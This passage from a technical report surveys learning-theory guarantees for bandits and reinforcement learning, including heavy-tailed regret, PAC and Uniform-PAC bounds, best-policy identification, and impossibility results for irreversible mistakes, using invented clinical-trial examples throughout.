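The logarithmic rate also assumes that the success rates stay fixed as T grows. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved that for every policy and every T, some pair of options makes the policy do almost as badly as random guessing. The two success rates in such a pair may be nearly equal, so the loss need not be large. But Garivier and colleagues show that the worst-case loss for two options is at least √(2T)/20, or about 71 lost cures for a million patients and 707 for 100 million. The pair that causes this loss changes with T.

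### Explicit bounds on the average

Some policies have a regret bound that holds at every T. UCB1, which dates from 2002, adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to the observed success rate of a treatment that n patients have received, where t is the number of patients so far. It then picks the treatment with the highest total. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an observed rate is too high by more than its bonus is at most 1/t⁴, and the same holds for too low. If neither happens, the policy picks the weaker treatment only while twice that treatment's bonus exceeds the gap g, so it stops after 8 ln T / g² uses. Adding up the small failure probabilities gives

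E[W(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / g² + 1 + π²/3

For a gap of 0.1 and a million patients, the bound is about 11,060 uses of the weaker treatment, or 1,106 lost cures. This is 16 times the asymptotic figure, but it holds even when there are too few patients for the asymptotic figure to be accurate. For 1,000 patients the bound is useless, because it is about 5,500 uses, which is more than the number of patients.

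Both figures are averages over many imaginary repetitions of the trial, but a hospital runs the trial only once. An average of 680 wrong treatments could come from a 1 in 740 chance that 500,000 of a million patients get the weaker treatment, since 500,000/740 is about 680. One might expect a well-designed policy to make this chance negligible.

### How a few unlucky results cause a large loss

Fan and Glynn (2021) show in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that policies tuned to the asymptotic optimum have heavy-tailed regret. The probability of a very large loss falls only as a power of the loss, not exponentially.

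KL-UCB shows how this happens. For each treatment, it computes an upper limit, the highest success rate q for which n × KL(observed rate, q) is at most ln t. If the first k patients on the better treatment all fail to recover, its limit is 1 − t^(−1/k). The policy gives everyone else the weaker treatment, whose limit is slightly above 0.5. It tries the better treatment again only when that treatment's limit rises past 0.5, at around patient 2^k. After ten failures in a row, the policy waits until about patient 1,000, and each further failure doubles the wait. After 20 failures, a trial of a million patients ends before the policy tries the better treatment again.

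Each failure has a probability of 0.4, so 20 in a row have a chance of about 1 in 91 million. That is very small, but doubling the number of patients harmed multiplies the probability by only 0.4. This gives roughly

P[ W(T) > x ] ≈ x^(−1.32)

which is the exponent that Fan and Glynn derive for these success rates. As the two rates get closer, the exponent approaches −1. For 0.51 and 0.5, it is −1.03.

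For many continuous outcomes, including normally distributed ones, the exponent is exactly −1 whatever the gap. A single bad early result can then be enough to make the algorithm abandon the better treatment. With outcomes of variance 1 and a gap of 0.1, KL-UCB abandons it for a million patients if the first patient on it does about 5.4 standard deviations worse than average. The theorem's approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it determines the exponent but not constants or slowly changing factors.

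The opposite mistake, overrating the weaker treatment, is far less dangerous, because the policy keeps using a treatment it overrates and so collects more evidence about it. The weaker treatment could mislead the policy for most of the trial only by producing unusually good results for a number of patients proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially with T. About ln T bad results are enough to make the policy underrate the better treatment for most of the trial, because it then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

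The regret in typical runs does not show how likely a very large loss is. In the example with normal outcomes, a central limit theorem by Fan and Glynn gives a mean regret of about 276 after a million patients, with a standard deviation of about 105. A regret of 50,000 would be more than 470 standard deviations above the mean. If regret were normally distributed, this would effectively never happen, but its actual probability is roughly 1/T on a logarithmic scale.

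A low average number of wrong treatments gives little protection to a planner who gives large losses more than proportional weight. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong treatments, a chance of about 1/T of treating nearly T patients wrongly adds about T to the expected harm. The expected harm then grows roughly in proportion to T, although the average number of wrong treatments grows only as ln T.

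### A slightly wrong model

When the exponent is −1, even the low average depends on the model being right. KL-UCB for normal outcomes requires their variance as an input. If the true variance is 1.5 times the assumed one, the exponent is −2/3 and the expected number of wrong choices grows roughly as the cube root of T. If it is twice the assumed one, the expected number grows roughly as √T.

Results that come in runs, as they might when an illness's severity varies with the season, have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn calculate tail exponents for a best option with a long-run success rate of 0.8 and a competitor at 0.7. If results are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the best option's chance of success is 0.85 after a success but 0.6 after a failure, the exponent is −0.76, and the tail is too heavy for logarithmic regret.

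They also simulated KL-UCB. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.4 over 5,000 steps, the exponent approached the predicted −1.36, and for 0.475 and 0.4 over 10,000 steps it approached −1.26. For normal outcomes with a gap of 0.1, they estimated the chance that the policy would use the worse option at least 80 percent of the time. The exponent approached −1 when the assumed variance was right and −0.25 when the true variance was four times the assumed one. At T = 10,000, these exponents correspond to chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The simulations support the theory at modest horizons, but only for artificial data that follow its assumptions or depart from them in one controlled way.

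### The price of a lighter tail

A policy can reduce the risk of large losses by testing more. Fan and Glynn widen KL-UCB's confidence intervals by dividing the divergence by 1 + b. This multiplies both the tail exponent and, in the limit, the expected regret by 1 + b. They prove that any policy that guarantees an exponent of −(1 + b) or lower on every problem in a class must have at least this much expected regret in the limit.

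With b = 1, the policy for our two treatments needs 40 failures in a row instead of 20 before it abandons the better treatment for a million patients. The chance of this falls from 1 in 91 million to about 1 in 8 quadrillion. By the asymptotic formula, the expected number of wrong treatments rises from about 680 to 1,350, which means 68 more lost cures. The wider intervals also protect against a wrong model. With normal outcomes, regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed variance.

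In simulations with normal outcomes and 7,000 steps, raising b from 0 to 0.75 moved the exponent from about −1 to about −1.75, as predicted. For a loss of 5,600 wrong choices, this lowers the chance from 1 in 5,600 to roughly 1 in 3.6 million. If a large loss would be catastrophic, this reduction seems well worth 75 percent more regret on average.

*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) sets a stricter standard, under which a policy is light-tailed only if the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^β) for some positive β. No policy that meets the condition of the Lai and Robbins theorem is light-tailed. Widening the intervals by a constant factor is therefore not enough, and the learner has to give up logarithmic regret.

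Their own policy explores more than standard confidence-bound policies at the beginning and less towards the end. For two options, its expected regret is at most on the order of √(T ln T) on every problem, and its probability of losing a fixed fraction of T is on the order of exp(−√T). They prove that no policy with the best worst-case regret can make this probability fall faster.

The mechanism described above explains the increase in wrong treatments. The probability of k misleading results falls exponentially with k, so reducing it to exp(−√T) requires the policy to wait for a number of bad results proportional to √T before dropping a treatment. Since the policy can't distinguish a good treatment with bad luck from a weak one, it gives the weak one to about as many patients. The number of wrong treatments then grows roughly as √T instead of ln T.

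These rates leave out constants, which can determine which policy is safer at a given T. With a million patients, exp(−c√T) is about 1 in 22,000 for c = 0.01 but less than 1 in 10^43 for c = 0.1. The first risk exceeds the 1 in 91 million calculated above for ordinary KL-UCB, so a light-tailed policy isn't necessarily safer for a trial of that size.

A planner can also fix a failure probability δ in advance. A confidence-bound policy designed for that δ keeps the regret for K options within the order of √(KT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, but the guarantee holds only for that δ. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give a single policy whose bound, of the order of √(KT) × ln(T/δ) / √(ln T), holds for every δ. A planner can therefore use the same policy to bound the loss at failure probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, much as a Uniform-PAC guarantee covers every ε.

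Recent work extends these results to learners that know less about the rewards. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) studies the tails of asymptotically optimal policies without restricting rewards to a family such as the normal distributions. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) gives finite-time guarantees for expected regret and the tail of the regret distribution when the learner does not know the scale of the rewards, provided that extreme rewards are exponentially rare. A policy that has to work for all such rewards can't have logarithmic expected regret, though it can come arbitrarily close. A clinical trial with outcomes of unknown variability could use such a policy without guessing a variance, and so avoid the error that turned logarithmic regret into a power of T in the examples above.

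## Proofs that compare the guarantees with one another

Regret and the count of ε-errors both summarise the same sequence of gaps Δ(k), but a learner can have an excellent bound on either one and still do very badly on the other. Dann and colleagues found this when they worked out which guarantees imply which in episodic tasks.

### Two learners over a million episodes

Suppose two learners each go through a million episodes, and the largest possible gap is 1. The doubling learner follows the best policy except in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it follows the worst one. The steady learner follows a policy that is 0.05 worse than the best in every episode.

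The doubling learner makes 20 errors in a million episodes, so its regret is 20. This regret rises by 1 each time the number of episodes doubles, which is the logarithmic growth that bandit theorists aim for. But the errors never stop, so its number of ε-errors at ε = 0.1 has no finite bound. The twentieth error comes in episode 524,288, after more than 260,000 episodes without one, and is as bad as the first. The steady learner makes no ε-errors at ε = 0.1, but its regret reaches 50,000 in a million episodes and keeps growing at the same rate.

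A hospital that wants to cure as many patients as possible should choose the doubling learner, which loses 20 cures, compared with 50,000 for the steady learner. If a gap of 1 would wreck a machine, its operator should choose the steady learner and accept 5 percent less output, because the doubling learner would wreck the machine in its first episode.

For cases in between, let M be the harm from one error of size 1 divided by the harm from one error of size 0.05. Over a million episodes, the doubling learner does less total harm if M is below 50,000. M is 20 if harm is proportional to the gap, 400 if it grows with the square of the gap, and 8,000 if it grows with the cube. The steady learner is the better choice only if harm rises more steeply than the cube, or if a shortfall of 0.05 does practically no harm. Over a billion episodes, M would have to exceed 33 million for the steady learner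 to be the better choice.

### No learner can have both guarantees on every bandit

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve both sublinear expected regret and a finite PAC bound for small ε on all two-armed bandits whose outcomes are success or failure. Sublinear means the average regret per episode goes to zero. Since a bandit is a simple episodic MDP, the theorem also rules out achieving both for episodic MDPs in general.

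Their proof, like Lai and Robbins's, compares two problems. Suppose the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and that, with some positive probability β, the learner uses the weaker treatment at most N times in total. Now suppose that treatment's rate is 0.7 instead, which makes it the better one. A failure on it now has probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, and a success is more likely, so each result is at least 0.6 times as likely as before. With probability at least β × 0.6^N, the learner therefore still uses the treatment at most N times, and after the last use it loses an average of 0.1 cures per patient. This probability may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as T grows, so the expected regret grows in proportion to T.

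A learner with sublinear expected regret on every such bandit must therefore use the weaker treatment infinitely often, with probability 1. The two guarantees conflict because expected regret averages over all runs, including unlucky ones, while a PAC bound excludes a share δ of them.

How much this matters depends on the cure rates and the number of later patients. When the rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the trial with 877 patients per treatment picks the wrong treatment about once in 85,000 runs. Its expected regret is 88 cures during the trial, plus about 1.2 for every million later patients. The linear growth becomes serious only over something like a trillion patients, where it amounts to 1.2 million lost cures, compared with about 135 at the rate of Lai and Robbins. But if the rates are 0.51 and 0.5, the same trial picks the wrong treatment about a third of the time, and the average loss is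 about 3,400 cures per million later patients. None of these wrong choices is an ε-error at ε = 0.1, so the PAC bound still holds.

### Turning one bound into another

A high-probability regret bound, like a PAC bound, can fail with probability up to δ, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that satisfies both. Whether either bound implies the other is a separate question.

Suppose a learner makes at most 1/ε² ε-errors, and no gap exceeds 1. With ε = 0.01, it makes at most 10,000 errors. In the worst case each has size 1, and every other episode has a gap of 0.01. Over a million episodes, this adds up to a regret of about 20,000. In general,

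R(T) ≤ 1/ε² + εT

A smaller ε increases the first term and a larger one increases the second. Regret is lowest when ε is about T^(−1/3), which makes it of order T^(2/3). The best possible worst-case rate is √T, or 1,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants. Dann and colleagues prove that no general conversion can do better than T^(2/3) by constructing a learner that satisfies the PAC bound and has regret of that order.

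Even this conversion works only for one T, because the analyst has to fix ε in advance. With ε = 0.01 and 100 million episodes, the regret can reach about a million. Many algorithms with PAC guarantees do stop learning once they have a policy within ε of the best, and from then on they behave like the steady learner.

The doubling learner shows that a regret bound does not imply a finite PAC bound. This is true of any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, because a learner can space its errors far enough apart to stay below the bound and still make infinitely many.

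A learner can satisfy a high-probability regret bound and still have large expected regret. Suppose a learner tosses a biased coin at the start and gives every patient the weaker treatment with probability 0.05, and the better one otherwise. Its regret is zero with probability 0.95, but if the treatments' cure rates differ by 0.1, its expected regret is 5,000 cures per million patients.

### One bound for every accuracy

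Dann and colleagues proposed Uniform-PAC to close these gaps. A learner is Uniform-PAC if

P[ N(ε) ≤ F(ε) for every ε > 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ

where F(ε) is polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. An ordinary PAC bound allows a separate failure probability for each ε. Here a single event of probability at least 1 − δ has to cover all of them. The doubling learner fails this test at ε = 0.5 and the steady learner fails it at ε = 0.01, since both make infinitely many errors of the relevant size.

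A Uniform-PAC learner satisfies the ordinary PAC bound for every ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it also converges to optimal behaviour, because only finitely many gaps exceed any given size.

The regret bound takes slightly more work. Suppose again that F(ε) = 1/ε². The learner then makes at most 4 errors larger than 0.5, at most 100 larger than 0.1 and at most 10,000 larger than 0.01. If we sort its errors from largest to smallest, the jth can be no larger than 1/√j. Adding up the first T of them gives

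R(T) ≤ 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T

For a million episodes, this is 2,000, a tenth of what the PAC bound for a single ε gave. The figure is lower because the uniform bound limits how many errors can be large, whereas the single bound allowed all 10,000 to have size 1. More generally, if F(ε) is C₁/ε + C₂/ε² up to logarithms, the regret is at most of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂), again up to logarithms. This bound holds for every T in the same run and grows at the best possible worst-case rate.

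Every Uniform-PAC learner is also PAC, so the impossibility theorem applies to it, and its expected regret still grows linearly on some bandits.

### How UBEV obtains a uniform bound

The algorithm that Dann and colleagues built to meet this standard is called UBEV, for "Upper Bounding the Expected Next State Value". Before each episode, it plans backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it takes the average reward so far and the average value of the states that followed, and adds an allowance for uncertainty to both. It caps the results at the largest values they could possibly have. The learner then follows the policy with the highest totals for one episode, adds the new observations and plans again. For an action tried n times in a given state at a given step, the allowance is based on the width

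φ(n) = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. For the value of the following states, UBEV multiplies φ(n) by the number of steps that remain.

Earlier algorithms with high-probability regret bounds already used optimism, but their confidence intervals had widths of order √(log T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far. This width grows while an action goes unused, as in the rule of Lai and Robbins. Suppose 1,000 patients have received the weaker of our two treatments, with an observed success rate of 0.5. The top of its interval reaches 0.6, the better treatment's true rate, at about patient 22,000, and before long the learner tries it again. After 2,000 uses with the same observed rate, the top reaches 0.6 at about patient 485 million. Every retest narrows the interval a little, but log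 T has no upper limit, so another retest always follows. A bandit learner needs these retests to keep its expected regret sublinear, but they rule out a finite bound on the number of ε-errors.

UBEV's width depends only on n, so an action's interval stays the same while the action goes unused. For two treatments with δ = 0.05, the width falls below 0.05 after about 4,330 uses. As long as the intervals contain the true values, the weaker treatment's upper limit is then below 0.6 and the better one's is not, so the learner never gives the weaker treatment again. The 4,330 uses are about five times the 877 patients of the fixed trial, but the fixed trial requires choosing ε in advance and UBEV does not.

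The iterated logarithm appears because UBEV never stops using new data, so its intervals have to hold for infinitely many sample sizes. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n random results will stray from its mean by about a constant times √(log log n / n) infinitely often. An interval that shrinks faster than this will eventually be wrong. ln ln n grows very slowly, from 2.6 at a million observations to 3.3 at a trillion. A simpler method is to assign each sample size n a failure probability proportional to δ/n². This gives a width of order √(log n / n), which is also enough for Uniform-PAC but makes the learner learn more slowly.

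The bound on errors follows the reasoning used for R-max and UCRL. Pairs of states and actions that the policy hardly ever reaches contribute at most ε/3 to the gap, so a gap above ε requires a wide interval somewhere the learner often goes, and going there narrows it. Since no part of UBEV depends on ε, the argument covers every ε in the same run. Up to logarithms, the number of ε-errors is at most of the order of

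SAH⁴/ε² × min{1 + εS²A, S}

Dann and colleagues also give a lower bound on the order of SAH³/ε² for any algorithm. UBEV is therefore within a factor of H of the best possible when ε is below 1/(S²A), which is 0.005 for ten states and two actions. Its regret bound grows as H²√(SAT) once T is large. These results depend on the task restarting after every H steps, and Dann and colleagues left open the extension to tasks without restarts.

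### A limit on each episode

A Uniform-PAC guarantee limits how many bad episodes there will be, but not when they come. If F(ε) is 100/ε², the learner may still have dozens of errors of size close to 1 ahead of it at episode 10 billion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, object to this on behalf of patients in clinical trials, who should get better treatment as the data accumulate. Their guarantee limits the gap in every round:

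P[ Δ(t) ≤ F(t) for every t ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here F(t) is a power of 1/t multiplied by logarithmic factors. F(t) can shrink no faster than 1/√t, because the gaps add up to the regret, and a faster rate would make the regret smaller than the worst-case minimum. A learner that achieves 1/√t up to logarithmic factors is also Uniform-PAC with a near-optimal bound. If every suboptimal choice is worse than the best by at least some amount g, that learner's regret stays below about 1/g times logarithms of 1/g and 1/δ, however long it runs.

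Elimination algorithms achieve this rate. They keep a list of options that might still be the best, sample from that list and remove an option for good once the data show that it is worse. For K options, Liu and colleagues prove that successive elimination has, up to a constant,

F(t) = √( K ln(Kt/δ) / t )

For two treatments with a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound falls below 0.1 at about patient 2,300, ignoring the constant. A hospital could then say after which patient nobody should receive the weaker treatment, which it couldn't do with only a limit on the number of errors.

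Optimistic algorithms do worse. Those with log t in their widths keep retesting forever, so they have no such guarantee. lil'UCB, whose widths involve the iterated logarithm of n, as UBEV's do, makes only finitely many errors, but the last ones can come very late. While the weaker option goes unused, its interval stays the same and the leader's interval narrows with each use. If the weaker option's upper limit is only just above the leader's observed rate, the leader's upper limit can take a very long time to drop below it and trigger one more test. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a small gap g, such a test can come at around round 1/g⁴, while elimination is finished by about round 1/g², up to logarithms. With g = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds against 100, constants aside. They state that the result holds for all optimistic algorithms with widths of a similar form, which suggests that UBEV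 has the same weakness.

Liu and colleagues note that optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret at first and higher regret later, so the better choice depends on how long the learner will run. Like the 400-patient policy, elimination can permanently drop the best treatment, with probability up to δ. Its expected regret therefore grows linearly, as the impossibility theorem implies.

For episodic MDPs, the only algorithm they offer is far from practical. It estimates the value of every deterministic policy and eliminates the bad ones. To make the estimates accurate, it explores using the widths of its confidence intervals in place of the real rewards, which directs it to the remaining policies with the most uncertainty. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, or about 10^30 for ten states, two actions and ten steps. The bound on the gap is of order √(S³AH⁵/t) × log(tSAH/δ). In this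 small example, it falls below 1 only after about 240 billion episodes, again ignoring constants.

### Why a careful learner can be slow to find the best policy

Often the aim is to end up with a good policy that others can use, such as a treatment protocol. A low-regret learner can supply one by a simple conversion. Run it for K episodes, then return one of the K policies it used, picked at random. The expected gap of that policy is the regret divided by K. According to *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022), a regret bound of C₁K^a + C₂, with a below 1, yields a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of the order of

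(C₁/ε)^(1/(1−a)) + C₂/ε

With a regret of 10√K and ε = 0.1, the conversion requires 10,000 episodes. On the hardest problem of a given size, it can be as good as any other method.

On some problems, this conversion can require far more samples than necessary. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives a family of MDPs with S states on which any low-regret learner using the conversion needs about 2^S samples to find the best policy, or about a million for 20 states. The paper's algorithm, Moca, needs a number polynomial in S, so the ratio between the two grows without limit as S increases.

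An invented medical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a complication occurs in one patient in a million under a mild drug and in half of all patients under a harsh one, and doctors need 100 cases to learn how to treat it. A learner with low regret gives nearly everyone the mild drug, so it needs about 100 million patients. A learner whose only aim is to find the best protocol needs only 200, because it gives them all the harsh drug and deliberately harms about 100 of them.

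The difference matters only if it is important to treat the complication correctly. With an ordinary bounded reward, treating it wrongly loses at most one cure per million patients, so a doctor who accepts ε = 0.01 could ignore it. The exponential separation in *Beyond No Regret* likewise appears only when ε is exponentially small. But a planner who cares about rare disasters may need an ε that small.

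Later results show that the pattern extends beyond small tables of states. In linear MDPs, where d known features determine the rewards and transition probabilities, *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* shows that low-regret learners, including the standard optimistic algorithms, can need at least d times as many episodes as an algorithm designed to find a near-optimal policy. However, *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one optimistic algorithm, BPI-UCRL, is close to optimal when transitions are deterministic.

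### Deciding when to stop sampling

Research on best-policy identification does not consider regret. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a learner with a sampling rule for choosing what to try next, a stopping rule for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, and a decision rule for naming a policy. The learner must stop in finite time with probability 1 and name the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ. Sample complexity here is the number of samples the learner takes before stopping.

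To name the better of our two treatments, the learner has to rule out every pair of success rates for which the other treatment would be at least as good. The hardest pair to rule out is close to 0.55 for both. If half the patients get each treatment, each result counts against that pair by an average of about 0.0051 on the scale of the log likelihood ratio. The learner therefore needs roughly

198 × ln(1/δ)

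patients, or about 590 for δ = 0.05, of whom half get the weaker treatment. Theorists call the factor in front of the logarithm, here 198, the characteristic time. It depends on the actual success rates, which the learner doesn't know, so a good method has to estimate from the data how to divide its samples.

For bandits, Track-and-Stop achieves the characteristic time as δ, the permitted failure probability, goes to zero. "Asymptotically optimal" refers here to that limit, whereas in the rest of the report it refers to a limit in time. A method that needs an extra 10,000 patients whatever δ is would still be asymptotically optimal. At δ = 0.05 it would need about 10,600 patients instead of 590, and the extra patients would fall below a tenth of the total only at a δ of about 10^−198, which is far smaller than any hospital needs. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis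 of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop*, have since analysed the method at ordinary values of δ.

Research on MDPs went through the same stages. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification* gives asymptotic guarantees for the KLB-TS algorithm, which is for learners with a simulator. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) presents Navigate and Stop, an algorithm for learners without one, which chooses its path so that it visits states and actions in close to the ideal proportions. Its guarantee is also asymptotic, and the paper leaves open how the time needed to move around the MDP affects the number of samples at moderate confidence.

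*Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first finite bound for Navigate and Stop, for tasks with deterministic rewards. Like the asymptotic result, the bound contains the characteristic time. It also depends on the connectivity of the MDP (how easily the learner can get from one state to another), the curvature of the optimal characteristic time (how sharply the characteristic time responds to small changes) and other quantities specific to the problem. These additional terms disappear in the limit. Because they depend on the unknown MDP, a planner can't work out the number of samples in advance without assuming something about the MDP.

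Other finite bounds for this problem are still loose. Kone and Jamieson present an asymptotically optimal and computationally efficient algorithm in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026). They note that the algorithm's guarantees do not show how the number of samples depends on the number of states, actions or steps, and list tight bounds at moderate confidence as an open problem.

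More is known about the easier task of returning a policy within ε of the best, where a planner needs to know only the size of the MDP. *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) cites a lower bound on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes for the hardest MDP of a given size. The best earlier algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors when ε is small enough, but other terms can dominate when ε is larger. For example, one bound from 2019 has an additional term of H⁵S²A/ε, which is larger than the 1/ε² term when ε is above 1/(H²S), or 0.001 for ten states and ten steps.

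Without restarts, even this task can be infeasible. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) considers a learner that must return a policy with a nearly optimal long-run average reward from one unending run. Suppose one course of treatment gives better results for the first N steps and another does so in the long run. A learner with low regret may stay with the first treatment for a long time, and it would have to know N to tell when its record is long enough to show which is better in the long run. The paper proves that no learner without a simulator can have a sample bound polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a measure of how much the starting state affects the total reward.

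## Impossibility proofs for mistakes that cannot be undone

When an error is irreversible, a learner may have to make the decisive choice before it has any evidence, so no learner can keep its regret low in every environment. A learner can still be optimal in the limit, because that standard does not count the loss, but achieving this may require actions that could destroy the learner.

### Two mirrored environments

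Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example that goes back to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. In medical terms, the learner is a doctor who can start a patient on drug A or drug B. In one environment, drug A cures the patient for good and earns a reward of 1 every day, while drug B does permanent damage, so the reward is 0 every day whatever the doctor does later. The other environment is the same with the drugs swapped. The doctor doesn't know which environment applies, and the first dose determines every later reward.

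Let p be the probability that the learner starts with drug A. Before the first dose it sees nothing that differs between the environments, so p is the same in both. Over m days, its expected regret is

(1 − p) × m if drug A is the cure

p × m if drug B is the cure

The expected regrets in the two environments add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. Therefore, no learner can have sublinear regret in both environments. Leike gives the figures for deterministic learners, whose regret is 0 in one environment and m in the other. A learner that tosses a fair coin instead has an expected regret of 500 in each environment over 1,000 days.

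No sublinear regret bound can hold in both environments with a failure probability below ½ either, because in at least one of them the learner loses everything with probability ½ or more. Only information from before the first dose can help. If earlier research makes it 99 percent likely that drug A is the cure, a doctor who gives drug A has an expected regret of 10 over 1,000 days. This regret still grows linearly with the number of days, but it is a fiftieth of the expected regret of choosing by coin toss.

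### How the other guarantees count the trap

A learner that starts with the harmful drug makes one ε-error and has a gap of zero from the next day on, like the doctor whose single wrong dose led into a trap. It therefore satisfies a sample-complexity bound of N = 1 and is optimal in the limit.

Every other policy also passes both tests, because no choice makes any difference after the first day. A doctor who always picks the wrong drug therefore meets the same guarantees as one who knows the right drug. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, point out that a learner counts as optimal even if it actively leads itself into an inescapable "hell". They think this is probably unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments, and note that it also affects PAC algorithms for finite MDPs.

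Sample-complexity bounds and asymptotic optimality compare a learner with the best policy from its current position, so a learner in a trap is judged only against what is still achievable there. Regret is measured against the best policy from the starting point, so no learner can guarantee sublinear regret when mistakes cannot be undone.

A finite bound on ε-errors or a guarantee of optimality in the limit can force a learner into a trap. Suppose a safe drug earns 0.5 a day and leaves the patient's condition unchanged, while a new drug either cures the patient, earning 1 a day from then on, or does permanent damage. If the new drug is a cure, a learner that never tries it falls short by 0.5 every day and so makes infinitely many ε-errors for any ε below 0.5. A learner whose finite bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ must therefore try the drug with at least that probability. The two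 possible environments look identical until it does, so it is just as likely to try the drug when the drug is harmful. With δ = 0.05, it permanently harms the patient in that case with probability at least 0.95, and a smaller δ raises this minimum. A learner that must be optimal in the limit in both environments tries the drug with probability 1.

### Optimality in the limit for arbitrary environments

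The example has only two possible environments. The most general theory allows any computable environment, one where a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the history so far. These environments may change without warning. No finite bound holds for a class this broad, so theorists have looked for guarantees in the limit.

Asymptotic optimality has three forms. Let Δ(t) again be the gap at step t, on the 0-to-1 scale. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if Δ(t) goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of Δ(1) to Δ(t) goes to zero with probability 1. A learner like the doubling learner, which keeps making errors but ever more rarely, can therefore be weakly but not strongly optimal. A learner is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected gap goes to zero.

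Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic learner is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose a painkiller gives a patient a reward of 0.5 a day, and a day without it gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 days carry about a quarter of the discount weight, so a 29-day break loses about a quarter of the achievable value. A strongly optimal learner must stop imposing such breaks after some day T.

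Another environment is identical except that after day T, a 29-day break makes the patient fully well, with a reward of 1 for every further day without the drug. The learner sees the same results as before, so it behaves the same way and never tries the break. Its value stays at or below 0.5, although a value of about 0.75 is available, so the gap never closes. A change of this kind can make any deterministic learner that stops exploring fail.

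No deterministic, computable learner can be weakly optimal either, because a computable environment can run the learner's program and reward every action except the one the learner is about to take.

Whether the average gap can go to zero also depends on the discounting. A learner's lookahead is the number of coming days that carry most of the discount weight. With geometric discounting, where the weights are powers of γ, the lookahead is constant. Lattimore and Hutter also consider a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) for day k, so that on day t, half the remaining weight lies beyond day 2t. To test a long plan on day 1,000, the learner must then explore for about another 1,000 days. Repeating such tests throughout takes up a fixed share of the learner's time, so not even the average gap can go to zero.

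For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal learner. It goes through a list of the environments in the class and acts as if the first one that fits the data were the true one. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps, but they keep occurring and get longer. The learner needs bursts because some rewards appear only after many exploratory actions in a row. No computer could run it, partly because there is no general way to find the first environment that fits the data.

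### AIXI, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

AIXI is Hutter's idealised Bayesian learner. It gives every computable environment some prior probability, updates these probabilities as data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly optimal over all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can permanently stop exploring.

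Leike presents the proof with an environment in which staying put gives a reward of 0.5 a day, while each exploration leads through a stretch of zero rewards that covers nearly all of the lookahead. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. A Bayesian learner's predictions about its own policy become accurate over time, so AIXI would come to expect almost no reward whenever it explores. But it never loses all belief in the true environment, where staying put is worth 0.5, so staying put would look better at those moments. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some point. In another environment that is identical up to that point but gives a reward of 1 a day for exploring later, AIXI falls short by 0.5 a day forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

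*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends Thompson's method to general environments. The learner draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one lookahead and then draws again. If the drawn environment predicts higher rewards than the learner receives, its probability falls. An environment that predicts rewards that are too low loses probability when the learner draws a better one and receives more than the first predicted. Leike and colleagues prove that this learner is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment.

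Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to whole plans. In the counterexample from Leike and colleagues, the learner keeps drawing environments in which two unrewarded steps unlock a higher reward, although the true environment has no such reward. After the first step it should turn back, but it is certain to take the second and so loses a reward of 0.5. This happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the method is weakly optimal, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) say that it is in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*.

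BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, usually acts like AIXI. But when the amount it expects to learn from exploring exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it spends a full lookahead period taking the actions it expects to learn the most from. According to Leike, BayesExp is weakly optimal if its lookahead grows more slowly than the time it has been running.

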